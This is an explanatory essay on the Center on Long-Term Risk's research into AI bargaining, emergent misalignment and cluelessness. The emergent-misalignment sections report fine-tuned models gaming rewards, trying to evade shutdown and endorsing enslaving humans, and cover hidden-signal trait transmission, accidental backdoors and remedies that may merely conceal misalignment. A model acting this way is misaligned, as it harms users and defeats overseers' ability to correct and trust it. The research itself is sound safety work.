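Researchers have used program games, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other players' programs before it acts. Being able to read the other programs helps with some problems of cooperation. For example, a program can cooperate only with exact copies of itself, which makes mutual cooperation stable even when each side would otherwise gain by cheating. But it doesn't solve bargaining problems. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between two people. The first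 slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both people get nothing. This can happen because each assistant may insist on its own person's favourite slot, expecting the other to adapt.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage to an ordinary, or default, program:

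1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it follows its default program.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes one that is better for at least one side and worse for neither.
4. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

The assistants could both propose the third slot whenever their first choices clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each player does at least as well by adding renegotiation to its program, if it is certain others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

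The players may still propose different improvements and end up with nothing. To reduce this risk, a program can offer a set of outcomes it would accept, which can vary with the other program. The programs then choose from the outcomes that appear in both sets. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that, under similar assumptions about beliefs, every player has reason to use a program that guarantees a minimum payoff, the lowest the player would get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe the guarantee as no less than each player's least preferred trade. In the scheduling example, the first two slots are efficient and the minimum payoff is 1 for each player.

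A player can safely offer this minimum because it gives a rival no more than the rival would get by conceding completely. The rival therefore has no reason to hold out for it.

The guarantee's value depends on which deals are possible. If Alpha and Beta could only split their 100 units 60–40 or 40–60, each would be sure of 40, which is 10 more than it expects from war. If they could split the units in any way, the worst efficient deal would leave one of them with nothing, and the guarantee would be worthless because each side expects 30 even from war. The guarantee is most useful against conflicts so destructive that both sides would do better to surrender, which probably include many of the catastrophes that CLR fears. DiGiovanni and colleagues also proved that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this minimum, because a sufficiently optimistic player will refuse anything less than its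 favourite deal.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The players commit at the same moment, and each can check exactly how the other's program would have responded to a different one. They must also believe that offering the minimum won't make rivals bargain harder, because a rival who did so would lose access to the minimum. But James Faville and Lukas Finnveden have pointed out that an AI might not examine its rivals so closely, and might instead demand more from anyone who uses SPIs. Finnveden also noticed that the published algorithm offers the minimum even to some aggressive rivals, who therefore have little to lose by bargaining harder. DiGiovanni expects a conditional offer to fix this, but has not yet confirmed formally that it works.

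### Why an AI might refuse

By definition, an SPI improves on any given set of strategies, but the prospect of an SPI may change the strategies that agents choose. In the dispute over 100 units, Alpha might give way and take 40 because a real war is worth only 30 to it. If the war would be simulated instead, fighting is worth 50 to Alpha, so it has no reason to give way. Insurers have a similar problem with customers who become careless once they have cover.

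Beta can anticipate that Alpha may give way less often if any war would only be simulated. Suppose Beta demands 60 and thinks there is an 80% chance that Alpha will give way to avoid a real war. Without the SPI, Beta expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54. If they agree to simulate any war and Alpha gives way just as often, Beta expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58. If the agreement leads Alpha always to hold out, Beta expects only 50 and should refuse it.

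Beta can protect itself by agreeing only if Alpha's demands meet certain conditions, and DiGiovanni suggests two possible conditions. **Participation independence** requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part in the SPI. **Foreknowledge independence** requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

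An agent can satisfy participation independence without satisfying foreknowledge independence. Suppose Alpha expects Beta to join the SPI, and decides to demand 60 whether Beta joins or not. This satisfies participation independence. But Alpha would have demanded only 50 if it had known that Beta would refuse, so it violates foreknowledge independence. If Beta does refuse, Alpha's higher demand makes a real war more likely. Participation independence protects a rival who joins, and foreknowledge independence extends that protection to one who refuses. DiGiovanni thinks the case for requiring foreknowledge independence is less clear, and regards both definitions as provisional.

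Even under these conditions, Alpha may worry that a rival will stay out of the SPI and treat Alpha's willingness to join as a sign of weakness. Whether it does depends on what it believes about such rivals, which is why the 2024 results needed assumptions about beliefs.

Even if everyone wants a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), they may want different ones. Alpha might insist on a lottery with even odds, and Beta on one that Beta wins 65% of the time. Both sides would do better under either lottery than in a real war, which is worth 30 to each, but if neither gives way, they fight anyway. The original dispute becomes a dispute over which SPI to use. This is the SPI selection problem, and the guaranteed minimum solves only part of it.

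### The April 2026 agenda

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) brought in outside experts for a workshop on safe Pareto improvements in February 2026. According to CLR, the experts stressed the need to clarify the basic ideas and to test AI models for behaviour that is unambiguously bad. CLR included both in the three-part agenda it published in April.

The first part would test whether AI models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, misunderstand what an SPI is, or become overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The tests would start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how much the results would reveal about future systems.

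The second part is theoretical research, along with a "pitch" to persuade AI companies not to rule out SPIs by accident, which could happen if early decisions remove other agents' reasons to agree. For example, surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The AI has a reason not to provoke threats against the metal cubes only if it already cares about them when it sets its demands.

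Developers could also make an SPI impossible to carry out. They might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war had already killed everyone, the AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests letting the AI adopt one without approval when it can't reach any humans, and thinks the added risk would be minimal. Companies may disagree, since many safety researchers fear an AI that can rewrite its own values once it loses contact with people.

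In the third part, CLR prepares for AI systems to do some of the research. It is building a benchmark to show which tasks it can safely delegate to them, such as finding flaws in an argument or proving a result. CLR plans to keep the benchmark private for now because companies could use it to train models in conceptual reasoning more generally.

By the summer CLR had made some progress on all three parts. It had published a short report on its first tests, and in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) invited others to help with the next steps. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* dropped several assumptions of the 2024 paper, so AIs in the new model can commit at different times, make partial commitments and choose when to learn about each other. However, the model is described only in words and doesn't yet extend the earlier proofs to these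 conditions.

Only one of the summer's eight fellows worked on SPIs, with Sauerberg as an outside mentor. CLR used its August reading course partly to find researchers it might hire. It has also published plans for the agenda in 2027, though it is still collecting expert comments and says it wouldn't be surprised if its priorities changed.

### Whether capable AIs need the help

A serious objection to the whole programme is that an AI clever enough to start a catastrophic war should also be clever enough to discover simulated conflict for itself. DiGiovanni accepts much of this and agrees that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) by default, but replies that "probably" isn't enough when the stakes are so high. AIs or their developers might make crude commitments before anyone has thought about SPIs, and later systems might be unable to undo them. DiGiovanni also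 doubts that general progress in AI will necessarily bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar kinds of bargaining. In April, CLR's researchers had the informal impression that models were mostly poor at thinking about SPIs, even with plenty of background material, though newer models may do better.

The reply best supports precautions that take little effort, such as telling developers which rules could prevent SPIs. The case for a larger research programme depends on how likely early mistakes are to be permanent, and CLR has published no estimate of that likelihood.

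A related objection is that highly rational AIs will all come to reason in the same way. Each could then treat its own choice as determining the other's, and both would choose compatible demands without needing SPIs. DiGiovanni answers that two AIs can share a decision theory and still model the situation differently or notice different evidence. DiGiovanni considers it more plausible that there will be several groups of similar reasoners, and that an AI will predict well only those in its own group.

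The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has studied the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. Acausal trade is an exchange of favours between agents who can't communicate or affect one another, each acting on what it expects the other to do. In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), an agent helps to promote the values of similar agents in distant parts of the universe, because its own choice to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too. A 2023 paper on CLR's research list treats this as a bargaining problem. It shows that the cooperators can reach an efficient result only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their different values, and suggests a standard bargaining solution as a natural compromise. A 2024 post on the same list doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and probably even those of superintelligent ones. It argues that an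 agent's choices are plausibly much better evidence about agents who share its values than about those who don't. If so, an agent that cooperates has little reason to expect the same from agents with different values, who are the only ones it could gain from trading with.

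## Research on malicious behaviour in language models

A simulated war suits Alpha and Beta because each cares only about its own share. Suppose Alpha also counts every unit of computing power that Beta holds as a loss of half a unit to itself. If Alpha gives way, it gets 40 units and Beta gets 60, which is worth 40 − 30 = 10 to Alpha. A real war leaves each side with an expected 30 units, worth 30 − 15 = 15 to Alpha, so Alpha would rather fight than give way. It would prefer a simulated war to either, since that is worth 50 − 25 = 25. But if Alpha counted each of Beta's units as a loss of more than one unit, it would prefer a real war to a simulated one, because a simulated war spares Beta the losses that Alpha wants to inflict.

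### Why malice could be worse than indifference

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) call this motive spite. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, they define a spiteful agent as one intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions. The definition covers vengefulness and hatred of a particular group as well as a general wish to do harm.

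An AI that was indifferent to people might kill them for their resources but would have little reason to make them suffer, whereas a sadistic AI would have a reason to keep its victims alive. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda*, the outcome could be "significantly worse than destruction of all value". The group had made a similar case about sadistic human leaders in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020).

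The researchers on spite hoped to prevent it even in AI systems whose developers had failed to align them. Agents generally try to preserve their own preferences, so removing spite early might have a lasting effect. They thought training could produce spite in four ways:

- A reputation for spite makes rivals give in, so training might reward it as a bargaining tool.
- If developers keep whichever agent scores highest, hurting the other agents pays directly.
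- An AI that imitates people might copy their vengefulness.
- A harmless lesson might generalise badly.

Some remedies require little effort. For example, developers could judge agents on absolute instead of relative scores, or replace games in which one player's gain is another's loss. However, rivals might offer worse deals to a well-meaning AI if they knew it was free of spite. CLR's researchers expected this effect to be small, but rated the work only "moderately more likely" to help than to harm. They also weren't confident that anyone could shape the goals of a misaligned AI.

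The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 agenda was about strategic threats and left hatred and sadism out of scope. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* later proposed testing current AI systems for properties that make catastrophic conflict more likely. The 2026 persona agenda moved from measuring these properties to understanding how they arise, and added motives for cruelty unrelated to conflict.

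### Insecure code and enslaved humans

The best-known experiment in this area began with computer code. Researchers at CLR, the Berkeley group Truthful AI and several other institutions presented it in 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Betley, Warncke and colleagues extended it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026).

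The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning or comment. After this training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

The researchers then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. A second language model graded each answer for harm and discarded incoherent ones. It judged 20% of the answers misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

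Three control experiments helped to narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning a model on secure code did not make it broadly malicious, and neither did training it to comply with harmful requests. The broad malice was also absent when the model was trained on the same insecure code but the user had asked for insecure code, for instance for a class on computer security. The code alone therefore can't explain the result, and Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal.

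The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The effect also appeared in a model with no safety training, so safety training can't be the only cause. Stopping the fine-tuning early didn't look like a promising remedy.

The team also trained models on 14,927 number sequences from a copy of GPT-4o instructed to be "evil and misaligned". Numbers such as 666 and 911 came up often. The trained models gave misaligned answers mainly when the questions were formatted like the training data. Removing the sinister numbers may not be enough to prevent this. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers deleted every sequence containing any of 34 such numbers, but sequences from a misaligned model could still make another model misaligned.

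A rate of 20% or 50% describes answers to a few questions the researchers selected, so it doesn't show how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict practical harm. The comparison with the controls is more informative than the rates.

### Poems, buildings and bad music

Later experiments used much milder training data. In *School of Reward Hacks*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its 2025 papers, Mia Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly) on harmless tasks such as writing poems or simple functions. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4.1 also wrote fantasies about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to evade shutdown.

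Misaligned models had shown odd tastes in art and music, so Anders Cairns Woodruff, a CLR summer fellow, tested whether training a model on odd tastes would make it misaligned. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, he fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The training data included no cheating, yet the model then gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average. Popular preferences, expressed in the same contexts and with the same force, had a notably smaller effect. The pattern also held for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

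| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o | 0% |
| Insecure code | GPT-4o | 20% |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | About 50% |
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | Various open models | Up to 40% |
| Unpopular aesthetic preferences | GPT-4.1 | 15.9% |

A commenter on Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become evil or merely contrary, since many evil opinions are also unpopular. Answering this would require testing the model on opinions that are unpopular but decent. Another commenter joked about checking whether "any old crap" would cause emergent misalignment, and a third reported trying this successfully. If almost any odd data has this effect, the result is less informative about malice in particular, though it would be a bigger problem for companies that fine-tune models.

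### The persona explanation

CLR explains these results in terms of personas, which are stable patterns of character and motives that a language model displays. Models first learn to predict text by many different writers, in which some traits tend to occur together. Fine-tuning on one trait may then bring out a whole character who has it. For example, someone who hides security flaws in a stranger's program probably has other bad traits, while someone who writes the same code for a class may not.

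According to Betley and colleagues, OpenAI researchers identified a "toxic persona" feature inside a model, a pattern of internal activity that training on insecure code strengthens and that unrelated questions then activate. The OpenAI researchers also found that emergent misalignment occurred only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and that a little further training on good examples notably reduced it. Researchers including some at Anthropic found "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. According to Soligo (2025), steering a model along these directions during fine-tuning affects which traits it learns.

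Anthropic has since set out a "persona selection model", in which a language model is like an author who can write many characters, including the assistant that users meet. Shallow Review's *Black-box safety* counted 17 papers on emergent misalignment in its 2025 survey. CLR helped to start a line of research that the largest AI companies then pursued, which is a considerable success for a group of its size.

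### How inoculation prompting works

CLR's researchers also led work on a way to stop a model from picking up a bad trait along with a useful skill. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Inoculation Prompting*, first with a harmless example. They wanted GPT-4.1 to learn to write in capital letters, but all their training examples were in capitalised Spanish.

1. They took short maths questions with correct answers in capitalised Spanish.
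2. They added an instruction to every example: "You always speak in Spanish."
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. They removed the instruction and asked the model ordinary questions on other subjects.

The model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. Without either instruction, it learned both to answer in Spanish and to use capitals.

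The likely reason is that training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. Suppose a model gives a 1% probability to answering an English question in Spanish. Standard training raises its score for that choice by an amount proportional to one minus the probability, or 0.99. If the instruction raises the probability to 99%, that figure falls to 0.01. The model then has almost nothing left to learn about answering in Spanish, but it still gives the capitals a low probability, so it continues to learn them.

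Two further tests support this explanation. An instruction that closely resembled an effective one, but didn't mention the bad behaviour, failed to prevent emergent misalignment. In the other, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

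For emergent misalignment, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially lowered the rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour they were trained on. This also helps explain the earlier control, because asking for insecure code for a class gives a reason for the code in advance, much as an inoculation does.

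Anthropic tested inoculation on an experimental model that it trained on some of its production coding tasks. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic found that inoculation cut the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75 to 90%.

### Side effects and attempted fixes

Inoculation may hide a trait instead of removing it. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad malice in an inoculated model. In 2026 Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke of CLR suggested that this happens because a model that always sees the same instruction during training can learn to show its new traits only when that instruction is present. This effect, which they call conditionalisation, can weaken the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one.

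Part of the technique's apparent success could therefore come from the change of prompt between training and testing. Riché and Warncke found across seven experimental set-ups that researchers can misread their results if they don't control for that change. Rephrasing the instruction from one example to the next reduced the problem and could restore the wanted trait, but more of the unwanted trait also appeared.

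A related danger is an accidental backdoor, a prompt that unintentionally brings back the bad behaviour. Riché and colleagues found that prompts with the same structure or keywords as the inoculation prompt could do this, as could prompts that negated it, so a developer might bring back malicious behaviour by telling a model not to be malicious.

Stratified inoculation prompting, a second fix from 2026, leaves some examples uninoculated. The developer trains on examples that are almost certainly safe with varied, ordinary prompts, so that the model also learns how to behave when the prompt doesn't mention evil. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that a safe pool of 5% of the data was enough if the developer repeated it until it made up a quarter of the training. The model then showed unwanted behaviour no more often than one trained on clean data. The method requires examples that the developer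 can confidently call safe, which may be scarce in tasks that people find hard to check.

The third fix replaces the instruction with an inoculation adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model or remove. They first train one adapter on the bad trait alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the bad trait, training pushes the second less towards learning it. The developers then discard the first adapter and keep the second.

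Inoculation with an adapter works even for behaviour that no instruction can produce. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded in a cipher the model didn't know. Ordinary inoculation failed because the model couldn't follow an instruction to use the cipher. With an adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, though it had seen no unencoded French in training. Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused instructions to produce it.

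Riché and colleagues compared three versions of the adapter with four other methods, across nine set-ups and five model families. On average, the adapters offered the best trade-offs between preserving the good trait and suppressing the bad one, but the margins of error were too wide to establish how much better they were. The simplest version suppressed bad traits strongly and created far fewer backdoors than inoculation prompting, but it preserved less of the good trait. The version that best preserved the good trait created substantially more backdoors than the simplest one.

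Another drawback of adapters, for anyone worried about s-risks, is that using one against malice would require a company to build a component that makes its model malicious. Someone could copy that component or leave it attached by mistake. The danger is slight with today's small research models but would be greater with a very powerful system.

Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiments, warns more broadly that common remedies, including corrective fine-tuning and mixing in good data, may conceal misalignment instead of removing it, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of a 2026 interview. For many commercial purposes, a trait that almost never appears is nearly as good as one that is gone, but this is less reassuring to people concerned about rare and extreme outcomes.

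### How much of this concerns s-risks

The misaligned models in these experiments differ considerably from the AI that CLR fears. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as diffuse and not directed at any goal. The same model praises Hitler in one answer and behaves well in the next. An agential s-risk would require an AI with a lasting wish to cause suffering, the ability to plan for it and enough power to carry it out. Experiments that count nasty answers to short questions don't test for any of these.

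The work closest to that concern is a 2025 study by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) of whether reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, makes models spiteful when they practise on games with a fixed total to divide. CLR had not published the results by December 2025. A clear result either way would be more useful for work on s-risks than identifying another cause of emergent misalignment, because developers could act on it by changing the games.

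The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) *A case for model persona research* also lists reasons why the persona approach might fail. A superintelligent AI might have a character too alien for human ideas of personality to describe. Enough optimisation might produce the same motives whatever persona a model started with. One commenter thought this was already happening, because companies now train models heavily on tasks where the models see the results of their own actions, which may give them a more settled self rather than a set of characters. CLR answers that the work is "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, and that no other experiments seem much more likely to carry over to those systems. According to Qureshi, Evans guesses that most sophisticated agency in models operates through personas, though reward hacking may be an exception.

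The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose to study malicious personas partly because it is uncertain about future systems. It sees no particular route to catastrophe as likely, so it looks for findings that would be useful in many scenarios. Its researchers expect that preventing malicious personas would probably reduce both extinction risks and s-risks. CLR also wanted to build a reputation with AI companies. In its 2025 plans it called the experiments "capacity-building research", and by that standard they can succeed without directly reducing s-risks. A company that respects CLR's work on inoculation may later listen to its advice on bargaining between AIs.

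The disadvantage is that outsiders might do the work they value without CLR. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to stop a chatbot from recommending murder, but much less reason to ask whether an AI that had escaped their control would be cruel or merely indifferent. Some of CLR's recent output has little to do with cruelty. A 2026 paper that Warncke worked on found that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than in OpenAI. This bias matters to investors, but it is hard to connect with astronomical suffering.

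In the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk announced that it would narrow its focus to malevolent personas. It gave no reason. The change moves its researchers back towards the question that first distinguished them from the rest of AI safety. The center's research agenda is now titled "Preventing Malevolent AI".

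## Choosing what to do when long-run effects are unknown

A technique that stops a language model from becoming malicious could prevent a lot of future suffering, but it might also reassure an AI company enough that it releases a dangerous system sooner. Nobody at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) can observe which effect is larger. Every group that tries to improve the long-run future has this problem, and some of CLR's researchers think it is far worse than most people in the field admit.

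### Better on some probabilities, worse on others

A person is clueless about an action when they have no non-arbitrary basis for judging whether its total long-run effects are good or bad. This is a deeper kind of ignorance than not knowing how a fair coin will land, since anyone can still work out what a bet on the coin is worth. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates cluelessness with an example from Andreas Mogensen of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI).

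A donor can pay for malaria nets that save a child's life, worth 10 units of value, or grant a wish to a critically ill child, worth 1. Saving lives may change the size of the population, which may change the chance that humanity runs out of natural resources. Future generations lose 100 units if that happens and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish. If the donor buys nets, the evidence fits any figure from 30% to 80%, and the donor has no good reason to pick one.

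The wish is worth 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6. If *p* is the chance of depletion after buying nets, the nets are worth 10 − 100*p* + 50(1 − *p*), or 60 − 150*p*.

| Chance of depletion if the donor buys nets | Value of the nets | Value of the wish |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 6 |
| 36% | 6 | 6 |
| 50% | −15 | 6 |
| 80% | −60 | 6 |

Under a rule called maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative is at least as good on every admissible probability and better on at least one. Neither donation beats the other in this way, so both are permissible. They aren't equally good, though, because a small bonus to one would then make it better. Even if the nets saved two children, they would be worth between −50 and 25, and neither donation would beat the other.

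In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that impartial concern for total consequences never justifies choosing one action over another. To prefer an action on impartial grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every consequence, would rate it higher. DiGiovanni thinks people always understand the consequences too coarsely to have such a reason, partly because there are important possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. People could still be guided by other values, such as honesty and compassion.

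### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people would tell the donor to buy the nets and ignore the speculation about resources. Kollin and three co-authors, all of whom have worked at CLR, try to turn this intuition into a theory, which they call bracketing. They offer two versions.

In bottom-up bracketing, the donor considers each beneficiary separately and sets aside those for whom the better choice is unclear. The nets are better for one child by 10 units, the wish is better for the other by 1, and the effect on future generations is unclear, so the donor buys the nets. In top-down bracketing, the donor looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear and chooses an option if it is better for all of those groups. The largest such group here is the two children together, so the donor again buys the nets.

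The versions can conflict. Suppose policies X and Y affect three people, and their results depend on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| X, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Y, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Y, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

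Policy Y is certain to produce the larger total. But nobody can say which policy is better for person 2 or for person 3, so under bottom-up bracketing only person 1 counts, and X ranks higher. Top-down bracketing avoids this result because the comparison is clear for all three people together. Kollin and colleagues therefore favour the top-down version.

A more serious objection is that both versions can rank options in a circle. One example has three options for two people and, again, an event of unknown probability.

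| Option | Person 1 | Person 2, if the event happens | Person 2, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A beats B because it is better for person 1 and the effect on person 2 is unclear. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A, since person 1 gets only 2 units less and person 2 is sure to get at least 8 more.

A circle like this seems to let people lose value for nothing. Suppose someone who holds A will receive three offers in turn: a slightly worse version of A, then B, then C. They foresee that they would swap A for C at the end, so they would accept B when it was offered. Their first choice is therefore between the worse A and B. They still prefer the worse A to B, so they take it, although they could have kept the original.

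Kollin and colleagues reply that a person should first discard any plan that is clearly worse overall than another plan they could carry out. The worsened version of A is clearly worse than C, which anyone who waits can choose, so only B and C remain, and the person ends up with B. This prevents the loss, but they aren't confident that it is the best way to extend bracketing to a series of choices. They suspect that it sometimes fails to recommend gathering information that a sensible person would gather.

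They conclude that, in practice, bracketing favours near-term causes, because people are generally more clueless about the far future. CLR hasn't followed this advice, and its main research programmes still concern powerful future AI.

The conclusion is also less secure than the donation example suggests, because the example treats all future generations as one beneficiary. DiGiovanni has since pointed out that buying nets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, with no way to judge the balance. If those people count separately, bracketing doesn't exclude them, and it may give no advice about the nets either.

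### GPI and the case for best guesses

GPI's researchers did much to develop the problem, and they disagreed about how serious it is. Andreas Mogensen concluded in *Maximal Cluelessness* that many of effective altruism's priorities conflict with reasonable assumptions about how to act under deep uncertainty. Tarsney (2020) built two simple models in which an action's effects become harder to predict further into the future, and reached mixed conclusions about longtermism. This loss of predictability reduces an action's expected benefit, whereas cluelessness makes it unclear whether the action's expected effect is good or bad.

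Greaves and MacAskill don't think any plausible degree of imprecision defeats their argument. They doubt, for example, that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident. They accept that the value of some lasting outcomes, such as extinction, may be clear, but they don't accept that anyone knows which actions make those outcomes less likely. Drawing on work by the philosopher Simon Friederich, they note that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, and that research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone build a biological weapon.

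MacAskill has also argued that unknown effects should cancel out, since nobody can tell which way they point. In the donation example, this would mean using the same 30% for both choices, and the nets would win by 15 to 6. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing the direction of an effect is no reason to think it is exactly zero, and a single new discovery could mean that the effects no longer cancel out.

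Richard Yetter Chappell defends ordinary judgement in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026). Chappell accepts that it is often very hard to tell what would be best, but thinks that claiming nobody could ever form a reasonable view goes much further. We can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad for the world, and Chappell is more confident of this than of DiGiovanni's premises taken together. Chappell also proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good long-run effects.

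One commenter imagined an "Anti-Richard" who thinks nuclear war would be good on balance, because the survivors might be more peaceful or kinder aliens might inherit the galaxy. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgement over Anti-Richard's. Chappell replied that every philosophical belief faces such a sceptic, and that one can only weigh the arguments and judge. The commenter answered that evolution has given people good judgement about jumping off cliffs, but not about everything that will happen until the end of time. Chappell's reply is a fair defence of having some long-run beliefs, but it gives much less support to a particular AI programme, because even the programme's visible benefits are disputed.

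Chappell borrows another argument from the philosopher Caspar Hare. In it, you have no preference between two very different holidays, and adding $20 to one wouldn't change that. The tickets are in separate sealed bags, you don't know which is in which, and one bag also contains $20. It seems obvious that you should take the bag with the money, even though you know you would have no preference if you could see inside. If so, a known benefit can justify choosing an option that you wouldn't prefer if you knew more. DiGiovanni thinks principles like this don't explain why the chosen option has better expected consequences, which is what an impartial altruist wants to know.

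### A competition to refute the argument

In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. It attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, didn't significantly change their minds and withheld a special prize of up to $50,000. Two of them had helped write the bracketing paper, so their verdict is only modest evidence that the argument withstands the critiques.

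The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even people with imprecise probabilities can rule some actions out. Suppose action A is worth 10 at one end of the admissible range and 0 at the other, B is worth 0 at the first end and 10 at the second, and C is worth 4 throughout. Neither A nor B beats C everywhere, but tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B is worth 5 throughout, so it always beats C. Clifton called this a "really neat argument" but doubted that it gives much guidance about what to do instead. For example, staying at a fairly responsible AI company might be the best option on one admissible set of probabilities and terrible on another.

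*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, by Magnus Vinding of the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), shared second place. Vinding objects that under maximality, a single probability assignment that doesn't support a clear preference can turn it into no preference at all. He prefers to say that one action is better than another to some degree. One of his example formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges of expected value by half the sum of their widths. A score of 1 or more means that the ranges do not overlap.

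In the donation example, the nets have a midpoint of −22.5 and the wish is worth 6, so the wish wins with a score of 28.5 ÷ 37.5, or 0.76. But if the chance of depletion after buying nets ranged from 10% to 50%, their midpoint would be 15, and they would win with a score of 0.3. The answer depends on where the range begins and ends, and Clifton's main worry is that nobody can say where that is in real cases. Vinding replies that vague boundaries are a reason to prefer a rule whose verdict shifts gradually as the boundaries move.

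DiGiovanni thinks it matters where the argument for cluelessness fails, if it does, because each answer favours different work.

| Reason for rejecting the argument | What it favours |
|---|---|
| An action is justified if it looks good once unclear effects are set aside | Near-term causes |
| People should form a best guess about all the consequences | Whatever looks best after weighing even strange considerations, which may include preventing extinction |
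| Some cautious actions are good without any arbitrary judgements | Those actions, perhaps including saving money until the situation is clearer |

### Strategic readiness

In its 2025 plans, the Center on Long-Term Risk included a "strategic readiness" agenda on when and how an intervention robustly reduces s-risks. It planned to combine near-term AI forecasts with its ideas about how s-risks might arise, and to model the effects of intervening under different conditions. It aimed to learn when to push for a technical measure as well as how to develop one.

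*Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, a short note by DiGiovanni from November 2025, defines "robust" by separating two easily confused conditions. An intervention has outcome robustness if moving its target in the intended direction would be good on balance. It has implementation robustness if it would move the target that way without doing greater harm elsewhere.

Helping humans rather than misaligned AI to settle space may fail on outcome, because each of those futures could go in so many ways that it is unclear which would be better. AI safety work may fail on implementation, because it could make AI companies complacent, or lower the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of a great-power war with new weapons.

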